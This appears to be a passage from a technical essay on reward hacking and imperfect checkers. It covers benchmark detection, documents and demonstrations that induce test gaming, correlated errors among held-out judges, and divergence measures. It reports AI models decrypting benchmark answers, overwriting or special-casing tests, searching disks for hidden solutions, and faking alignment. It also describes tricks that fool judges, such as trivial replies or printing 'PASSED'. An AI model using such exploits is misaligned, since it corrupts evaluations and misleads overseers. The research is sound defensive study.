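A generator can use what it knows about a particular checker only if it can tell that this checker is in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish evaluation transcripts from real use, and frontier models did so well above chance. On some benchmarks, three of them gave an average probability above 83% that the transcript came from an evaluation. However, recognizing that something is a test is easier than identifying which test it is, and a model may need to identify a particular benchmark to exploit a flaw in it.

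According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was being tested on in two tasks from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions. It then found the public source code, which contained both the encryption method and the key, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. When its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, it found another copy elsewhere.

Such cases had little effect on the overall score. In the revised system card for the model, Anthropic counted 11 unintended solutions of all kinds in the multi-agent version of the test. When it blocked the leaked sources and reran those problems, the model still got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

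### Training on documents about reward hacking

These observations don't show whether reading about exploits makes a model use them more. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested this with two sets of invented documents. One set described a Claude that is driven to maximize reward and often games its tasks, and the other described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of a model gaming a task.

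Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other. They then gave the models requests that invited gaming, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, and had a classifier judge the responses. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this further training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2%, and 2.9%. One of the other models showed no increase after the first set.

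They also tested a more blatant exploit with Haiku, after light training on answer format. The model saw the code that would grade its program, including comments that pointed out a way to overwrite the test. It attempted the overwrite in 0.02% of cases without further training and in 0.09% after training on documents about a reward-hacking Claude. Attempts succeeded only after training on those documents, in 0.03% of cases. At that rate, a best-of-100 search would have about a 3% chance of drawing a working overwrite.

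In effective n, the documents were equivalent to about two draws for ordinary gaming in the largest model and four or five for attempts to overwrite the test. Since the prompt already disclosed the flaw, the documents probably affected the models' tendency to use it more than their knowledge of it. The amounts of text were also large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens, and Hu and colleagues presented the results as preliminary.

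More realistic training afterwards brought test overwriting back to or near zero and weakened most of the other effects, but it may not remove the underlying tendency. In a further experiment, models showed very little reward-seeking reasoning after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning in a toy setting that encouraged hacking then brought out much more of it in the models that had read about a reward-hacking Claude. Measuring the exploit rate before reinforcement learning can therefore miss a difference that appears later.

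Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used documents to teach a model about hacks before reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is known mainly for finding that models that learned to hack the tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their training goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) note in *Shallow Beliefs* that one set of documents made the model more misaligned on its own until MacDiarmid and colleagues diluted it so that only 1% of the training text described reward hacking.

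Jose and Stastny ran a related experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, mixed with an equal share of ordinary text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A program could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly.

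With the documents, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Without them, hacking started later and less reliably, but the runs that learned it also ended with hacking rates near 100%. Jose and Stastny attribute the difference to both the knowledge in the documents and their favourable framing. The framing may have mattered more, because the training prompts already contained hints about the hacks.

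### One bad example in eighty

Hacks can also enter earlier training data as worked examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one for the solution and one containing the test, so it can solve the puzzle, change the numbers, or rewrite the test to always pass. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they know which passes are hacks.

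Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, although o4-mini had not been asked to hack the test. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the examples and trained them with RLVR, using the same hackable test as the reward.

RLVR alone had produced hacking in only two of eight models. After this fine-tuning, several of the others learned to hack within 100 steps of RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B went from a hacking rate near zero to 96% of its answers, and Qwen3-8B, which also started near zero, ended up hacking about as often. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

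The cleanest comparison is a run of Qwen2.5-7B on the same data without the hacks. Its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout RLVR, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy tested. So the hacking came from the few bad examples rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test. A smaller model that had learned to hack through RLVR alone left the test intact and changed the target number to something it could reach. But some of what the models learned was more general. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% over the two stages of training. There it mostly copied expected values from the tests, a different exploit from the one in its training examples.

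The models saw these bad examples five times during fine-tuning, shortly before reinforcement learning. Descriptions of hacks scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text are far more dilute. It is unclear whether dilution protects a model. Khalifa and colleagues found that, with 2,000 examples in total, hacking appeared later when hacks made up 5% of the examples than when they made up 10% or 20%. But they cite experiments by Souly and colleagues in which a fixed number of bad samples was enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

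### Shortcuts on unfamiliar tests

If models habitually look for shortcuts, they should also do so on tests that no model has trained on. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by violating the instructions. The models could read and edit the tests, although the prompt told them not to change them.

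GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote programs that detected the test and returned the expected value, while Claude models mostly edited the tests. On a version of LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases with a loose prompt, but in only 1% with a strict prompt that included an instruction to stop and report faulty tests.

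In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one. They typically tried to solve the task first, then searched the project's history, its hidden storage and finally the rest of the disk. Gui did not count recall from training as cheating.

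Some of the counted behaviour could be honest work. Gui puts listing installed software packages in the most serious category, but two of the tasks were to repair a software package and to fix a failure to link a library, and an engineer might run the same commands for those. Searching the storage for deleted versions of the code is harder to explain as honest work.

Gui attributes the habit to reinforcement learning in environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible, but the experiment includes no models without such training, so it can't separate that cause from pretraining. Zhong and colleagues' results have the same limit. The Countdown-Code experiment offers a little evidence for Gui's explanation, since six of the eight untouched models never started hacking even when RLVR rewarded it, but all eight were small.

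### What this does to the bounds

A pretrained model may have already learned a public checker's weaknesses from its pretraining data, so developers have to measure its exploit rate even if they have never used the checker in training. They also have to measure it with the prompt they will actually use, because GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending only on the prompt's wording.

Effective n can also look reassuringly small. Suppose the pretrained model in the table learned about the flaw from its pretraining data and exploits it once in 2,000 draws, and later training raises this to 1 in 20. The effective n is about 100 when measured from that pretrained model, but about 51,000 when measured from a model whose pretraining data never mentioned the flaw and that exploits it once in 1,000,000 draws. Developers usually have only the first model for comparison, because getting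 the second would mean pretraining again on different data. A KL penalty towards the pretrained model doesn't undo what that model learned in pretraining.

The size of this effect in practice is still unclear. The document experiments used concentrated doses, and no study cited here removed accounts of a particular flaw from the data for a full pretraining run and measured the change in p.

### Filtering, secrecy and later dates

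Filtering worked very well in Countdown-Code, but it required an exact way to recognize hacks. For pretraining data, developers often rely on *canary strings*, unique markers placed in files that should be left out of training. OpenAI recommends strictly excluding files that contain them and protecting published benchmarks with passwords. Filtering by canary string misses forum posts where people explain a checker's flaw in their own words, and copies of files that have lost their markers.

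A keyword filter would catch more documents, but it could remove the wrong ones. Hu and colleagues' two sets of documents used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, yet one set increased hacking and the other reduced it. Filtering out bug reports would also deprive the model of useful knowledge about debugging. Adding documents with a better message is unreliable too. Jose and Stastny hoped that their favourable framing would stop hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour, but models given that framing became more misaligned than models that hacked without it.

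If some hacks get through, later training can still discourage them. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), researchers used Countdown-Code with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations. They combined the test's reward with a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations. Hacking stayed minimal, and accuracy nearly matched that of training on the true reward. The method depends on most of the demonstrations being good, and the researchers don't expect it to prevent hacking in every case.

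If a checker is kept private, the generator can't memorize its answers or learn flaws unique to it during pretraining. OpenAI has moved toward tasks that experts write privately, though it calls this resource-intensive. Privacy helps less if the checker uses public components. For example, exiting early can work on any harness that runs the tests in the same process as the program. Dan and colleagues found that a scripted agent could pass SWE-Bench Pro tasks without touching the code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". They prevented this by applying each repair to a fresh copy of the environment and testing it there, which works even if the generator knows the trick.

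Hiding tests from models can also reduce their honest performance. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and prevented the models from editing them, but the models could still pass by special-casing the tests.

A checker written after a model's training cutoff can't have its answers in that model's pretraining data, even if the checker is public. The GPT-5.4-mini result on newer tasks suggests that this helps, though the result rests on 19 solved problems. Chen and colleagues point out that collections of recent tasks are small and cover fewer kinds of problem. New tasks may also run on an old harness whose flaws people have discussed for years, so the date of the harness matters as much as the date of the questions. This protection ends when developers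 train the next model on data that includes the new checker.

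## Correlated errors and the independence of held-out checkers

A common remedy for exploits is to train the generator against one checker and judge the result with a *held-out* checker, one that played no part in training, filtering or tuning the generator. If an exploit depends on a quirk of the training checker, the held-out checker should reject it. The less the two checkers' mistakes overlap, the better this works, but keeping the checkers separate doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ. If both were built from the same faulty data, for example, they can approve the same wrong answers.

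### How often one candidate fools both checkers

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts a share $p$ of bad candidates. The *error correlation* $\rho$ measures how strongly their mistakes coincide:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the checkers always make them together. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

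With $p$ = 5% and independent errors, 0.25% of bad candidates get past both checkers. With $\rho$ = 0.5, 2.6% do. Dividing by $p$ gives the probability that a bad candidate that gets past the first checker also gets past the second. This is $p + \rho(1-p)$, or 52.5%, compared with 5% if errors were independent. After training, this conditional probability is the relevant one, because by then most of the generator's bad candidates get past the training checker.

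| Each checker wrongly accepts | Both, if independent | Both, if ρ = 0.1 | Both, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 138 | 1 in 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 |

The better the checkers, the more a small correlation between their errors matters. If two checkers each miss 1 bad candidate in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same bad candidate about one time in a million. A correlation of 0.1 makes that about a hundred times more likely.

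The 52.5% is an average over many exploits. A trained generator often repeats a single exploit, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Countdown-Code. A held-out checker will then catch either nearly all the bad answers or nearly none, depending on whether it shares the flaw being exploited.

### Programs written by people who never conferred

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority's output. This can make the system very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

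Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

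Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged, and every shared fault they had analysed so far occurred in programs from both universities. One of their explanations is that ordinary testing catches the unusual faults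 and leaves the common ones. If so, a careful developer's checkers could be more alike in their final versions than in their first drafts.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work isn't enough. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. On any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

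$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The programs therefore fail independently overall only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins in a randomly chosen setting. In one setting each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in the other 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because two tails are more likely in the second setting.

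The variance replaces $\rho p(1-p)$ in the formula for two checkers, so uneven difficulty alone can produce a large correlation. Suppose about one bad candidate in ten is hard to judge, and each checker wrongly accepts these hard candidates slightly more than half the time but never accepts the other bad ones. The checkers then each have an error rate of 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even if they share no data, code or designers.

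*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which one program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.003% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, a majority vote needs 17 programs to reach a failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

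Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in groups of three with a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee the reliability of any particular group. Similarly, a second checker tends to help, but less than it would if its errors were independent of the first checker's.

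### Making the checkers different on purpose

Developers can also force the versions apart by requiring different languages, tools or methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case. If programs written with methods A and B have difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the chance that both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

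The covariance can be zero or even negative, if what is hard for one method is easy for the other. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. But they expect fewer joint failures than with a single method, as long as the methods differ at all and are equally reliable.

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better second checker. If two checkers each miss 5% of bad candidates and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% of bad candidates get past both. Replacing one with a checker that misses 10%, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other's, reduces this to about 1.2%.

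Developing versions separately can't fix a fault in the specification they share, though, and it can make such faults harder to catch. Airbus used separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

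AI developers run into the same problem when they write a rubric, a list of criteria by which a language model judges an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, describes an experiment in which a strong judge applied its rubric without growing more lenient during training. Yet judges that hadn't seen the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Another strong judge with the same rubric would probably have approved the trained model too. The judges without the rubric may have had other biases, but they would not necessarily repeat the rubric's omissions.

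### How alike language models' mistakes are

Many held-out checkers are now language models built with similar data and methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. This agreement rate differs from $\rho$, which measures whether two checkers fail on the same items, regardless of which wrong answers they give.

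In the HuggingFace data, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for those with the same base architecture. But two models of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, so switching to an unrelated model might leave most of the overlap in place. Company names are also not a reliable guide to which models err independently. On Helm, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

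More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even across companies and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

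$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities the models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected agreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend, which was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. The cause is still unclear.

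Errors in the answer key could produce some of this pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, and removing them barely changed the results. In one comparison of 15 models, the models' errors on individual items had a correlation of 0.69, even after the researchers removed a general trend with answer size. Averaging the models did not reduce their shared bias, whereas it would have shrunk independent biases almost fourfold. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so using models from different families would have helped little.

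### Nine judges with about two votes

Correlation also limits what a developer can gain by adding more checkers. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many judges take part, this never exceeds $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth about 2.6.

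The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A simulation with independent votes predicted about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Giving better judges more weight didn't help much. Across four datasets, standard methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes, even with access to the right answers.

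Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests that hard items might explain the overlap. When Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, the grouping accounted for only 7% of the gap, or 14% with finer groups, though items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models. The labels may also exaggerate the problem. Kohli took the most common of 100 human answers as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so judges that share a defensible minority reading all count as wrong. However, the votes were worth no more (2.0) on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies.

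Asking one checker about several answers raises a similar problem, because its errors may be correlated. When GRPO compares a group of answers, correlated errors don't fully average out within the group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.53 among errors on eight answers from a small Qwen model, which makes the eight worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for simple formatting problems such as units and percent signs, but between 0.38 and 0.69 for answers that need more complicated parsing, such as fractions, square roots and intervals. Gupta and Joshi caution that some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question.

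### Self-checks and judges from another family

A model that checks its own work is the least independent checker. In Zhou's experiment on self-judging, training made wrong answers more convincing to the original judge, which was the same model as the generator. A judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of this problem but may still favour answers that resemble its own.

Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 other models on more than 8,000 difficult questions. The judges had to decide whether each answer was right without seeing the solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

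The bias also extended beyond families. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, with the largest judges toward the lower end of that range. They conclude that using a held-out judge isn't enough without accounting for similarity. Their evidence is correlational, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

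Kim and colleagues show how the bias arises when a judge's own answers serve as the key, so that it accepts a wrong answer exactly when it would have made the same mistake. All the judges they tested overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some did so especially for models from their own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. A weak judge from another family may therefore reject good work as well as miss shared errors.

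Self-checking can also fail when a model has the knowledge to catch its errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites an experiment by Tsui with 14 open models. On average, 64.5% of the models' own errors survived self-checking, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Presenting an answer to the same model as someone else's work may therefore provide some of the benefit of an outside judge.

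Some exploits work across model families because they target something that many judges have in common. Gupta and Joshi report a study of trivial replies, such as a single punctuation mark or an empty opening like "Thought Process:". These replies got past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. They got past GPT-4o in 14.6% of cases and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 6.0%. If a generator learned this trick against a Llama judge, a Qwen judge would be a poor second check, even though it comes from another company.

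Switching to a different type of checker may help more than switching to another company's model. Another study in the survey found that simple patterns fooled judges that write out an assessment, in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only output a classification resisted them well. A program that looks for a specific final answer would also reject an empty opening. Such programs make errors too, mostly by rejecting correct answers in unusual formats, but these errors are very different from a language model's.

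The survey also describes a case in which a held-out judge failed outright. Researchers trained generators against language model judges and evaluated them with a separate "gold" judge that stood in for the true objective. When the training judges didn't reason before deciding, the generators exploited them at every size tested, and the gold judge exposed the exploitation. Generators trained against reasoning judges satisfied the gold judge too, but with outputs that fooled it. One of them won 89.6% of its comparisons in the creative writing part of the ArenaHard benchmark. Using a stronger training judge seems to have removed the exploits that worked only on the training judge and left those that worked on both judges.

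### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can use several checkers during training instead of saving one for the end. A reward model *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. The cautious method takes the lowest score, so an exploit has to work on every model. A milder method averages the scores and subtracts a penalty when they differ.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested these rules with a larger reward model as the true objective. With best-of-n, neither the lowest score nor the penalized average led to over-optimization in searches of up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The plain average led to over-optimization when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalized average reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

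These results look better than the theory of correlated errors would suggest, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found clear limits. They compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the other, each member was pretrained separately with its own seed, which takes far more compute. The separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, and both kinds did better than single reward models. Yet several forms of reward hacking survived in both, because every member made the same kind of error.

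In the same study, optimizing against one reward model didn't raise the score from another trained on the same data. This suggests that some errors come from randomness in training and differ from model to model. A held-out reward model can catch those. But errors that come from the data, such as human raters' preference for confident answers, will appear in every model trained on that data.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers, or heads, on a shared body. This model closely matched an ensemble of three full models. One would expect this if the full models already made much the same mistakes, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison that favoured members with small trainable additions throughout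 the network over members that differ only in the last layer. It also describes newer designs that average the weights of several reward models or send each prompt to specialized parts of one model. All of these save computing, but members that share a body also have more errors in common.

### How a held-out checker wears out

A checker remains held out only while its verdicts don't influence which generator the developer keeps. Suppose a developer does 100 training runs against checker A, half of them learn an exploit, and the developer discards every run that the held-out checker B rejects. If B misses each exploit with probability 52.5%, as in the earlier example, and always accepts honest runs, it approves the 50 honest runs and about 26 of the others, so about a third of the remaining runs have learned an exploit. If the two checkers' errors were independent, the share would be about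 5%.

B reduced the share of bad runs from a half to a third. But every remaining run has passed B, so a pass can no longer separate the good runs from the bad. If the developer picks one of them and reports B's score as independent evidence of quality, the score is misleading. Fresh test questions don't solve this, because B's systematic errors remain.

Adding a third checker helps less than one might hope. Han analyses answers that must pass a series of checks and finds that the errors still present after several checks are precisely those that are good at fooling them. If the chance of fooling a checker varies between bad candidates according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then a bad candidate that has passed $j$ checks passes the next one with probability

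$$\frac{a+j}{a+b+j}$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the shape of the curve. An error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.95. The first checker then misses 5% of bad candidates, the second misses 52.5% of those that reach it, the third 68% and the fourth 76%.

Han calculates how much the error rate is understated when checks are assumed to be independent. In the calculation, half of the answers start out right, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers, and the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, about 6 in every 1,000,000 accepted answers would be wrong if the errors were independent. With the correlation, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times as many. If there is also a *blind spot*, a group of errors that no available checker ever rejects, extra checks can't bring the error rate to zero. When 5% of wrong answers fall in the blind spot and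 half of all answers start out right, no number of checks can make more than about 95% of the accepted answers right. These results are theoretical and simulated, and they assume that all correct answers pass.

A held-out checker usually loses its value as an independent test more gradually than in the example with 100 runs. A developer may choose between two checkpoints by the held-out score, or start the next project from the previous winner. Each choice is a small best-of-n search against the held-out checker, and the effects multiply over successive rounds. Developers may also use disagreements between the checkers to repair the training checker. This makes training safer, but the training checker then reproduces some of the held-out checker's judgments, including wrong ones. The two checkers will therefore agree more often, which could look like a reason to trust the generator more.

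Measuring the correlation requires an independent source of truth, such as careful human review. If reviewers identify 1,000 bad candidates and checkers A and B each accept 50 of them, independence predicts that two or three will be accepted by both. An overlap of 26 would mean a correlation of about 0.5, so even a modest audit can detect a strong correlation. Han stresses that the bad candidates must come from the generator itself, because a checker may catch random errors very well but often miss the ones its own generator tends to make. The result may also change as the generator improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generators got stronger.

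Showing that a correlation is close to zero is much harder when the checkers rarely fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software with extremely low failure rates. The same difficulty applies to two checkers that each miss 1 bad candidate in 1,000. If their errors are independent, they will both miss the same bad candidate about once in a million trials. Confirming that rate would take about 3 million trials, each with a candidate already known to be bad.

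## Measuring the optimization a generator already carries

A count of draws leaves out any optimization done before the search, so a developer with a trained generator needs another measure. Possible measures include the generator's distance from its untrained base, how often its single samples exploit the checker, how much information it contains about the checker's errors, and the weight of the checker's score in the search. Each requires something developers may not have, such as an old checkpoint or a better checker.

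### Distance from the earliest base

Adding up the divergences of separate training stages gives too low a total, but an exact calculation is possible. Let $Q_0$ be the earliest base that nobody had optimized against the checker, $Q_1$ the trained generator, and $P$ the distribution of the answers that the system returns after its search. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

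$$D_{KL}(P\|Q_0) = D_{KL}(P\|Q_1) + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{Q_1(y)}{Q_0(y)}\right]$$

The first term is the divergence of the search alone, which for best-of-n is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The second is the log ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the answers the search returns. In the running example, where a best-of-100 search follows four rounds of best-of-10 training, the terms are 3.6 and 9.2 nats, which add up to the true total of 12.8. Averaging the log ratio over the trained generator's ordinary samples would give only 8.2, because the search tends to return the answers whose probability training raised most.

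A developer can therefore collect a few thousand returned answers, compute each one's probability under both models, average the log ratios and add the ceiling for the search. The calculation also covers prompt changes if $Q_0$ is the original model with the original prompt. Wahi uses a single distance of this kind for weights, selection and prompts.

The calculation requires the old checkpoint's probabilities, and sampling makes it noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that nobody can sum over the infinitely many texts a language model might write, so the usual estimate averages the log ratio over samples. That estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is. Their improved estimator averages over every possible next token at each position in a sampled text, instead of using only the token the model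 drew. Like the usual estimate, it is correct on average, and its variance is never higher.

If a developer can draw samples from the base but can't read its probabilities, the limits are much stricter. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method valid for all distributions can reliably certify a divergence above $\log N$ nats from $N$ such samples. Certifying the 12.8 nats of the running example would take at least 360,000 samples.

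Knowing the total may still not help much. If the checker's error always lies in an interval of width $M$, Wahi shows that moving $D$ nats from the base changes the average error by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$. For a pass/fail checker that never rejects a good answer, the error is 0 or 1, so $M = 1$. The limit then reaches 1, the largest change possible, at two nats and is uninformative from there on.

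A larger distance from the base also doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation. In an example from Wahi, a base produces three equally worthless outputs with equal probability, and the checker wrongly gives the second one full marks. A policy with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% is 0.28 nats from the base, but it produces the overrated output 15% of the time, down from 33%. Another policy is only 0.013 nats from the base and produces that output 40% of the time.

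### Why a small divergence can hide a rare exploit

The KL divergence is especially uninformative about rare exploits. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares how far a fixed divergence budget can raise the probability of an action that starts at $\delta$. Under a KL budget, the highest probability the action can reach shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ falls. Under a budget on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalizes boosts to rare events more heavily, it shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$. With a budget of 1 for each measure, the limits are as follows.

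| Exploit's rate under the base | Highest rate, KL budget of 1 nat | Highest rate, $\chi^2$ budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 4.3% | 0.0001% |

From the second row to the third, the exploit becomes a million times rarer in the base. This roughly halves what the KL budget permits but cuts what the $\chi^2$ budget permits by a factor of 1,000.

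Russo's main result is about filtered self-training, in which a generator imitates only its successful attempts. If the imitation is exact, the relative gain in success equals the $\chi^2$ divergence between the new policy and the old one. Suppose each whole answer is a single action and a pass/fail checker accepts a share $V$ of the old policy's answers. The divergence is then $1/V - 1$. Adding 1 gives $1/V$, the average number of draws per accepted answer, which is the search that the training round replaces. In this special case, a developer could recover the missing count from the two models' probabilities, without new samples or labels. But success here means only that the checker accepts the answer. Russo also shows that whether the true objective improves depends on how well the checker's preferences among actions correlate with the true ones.

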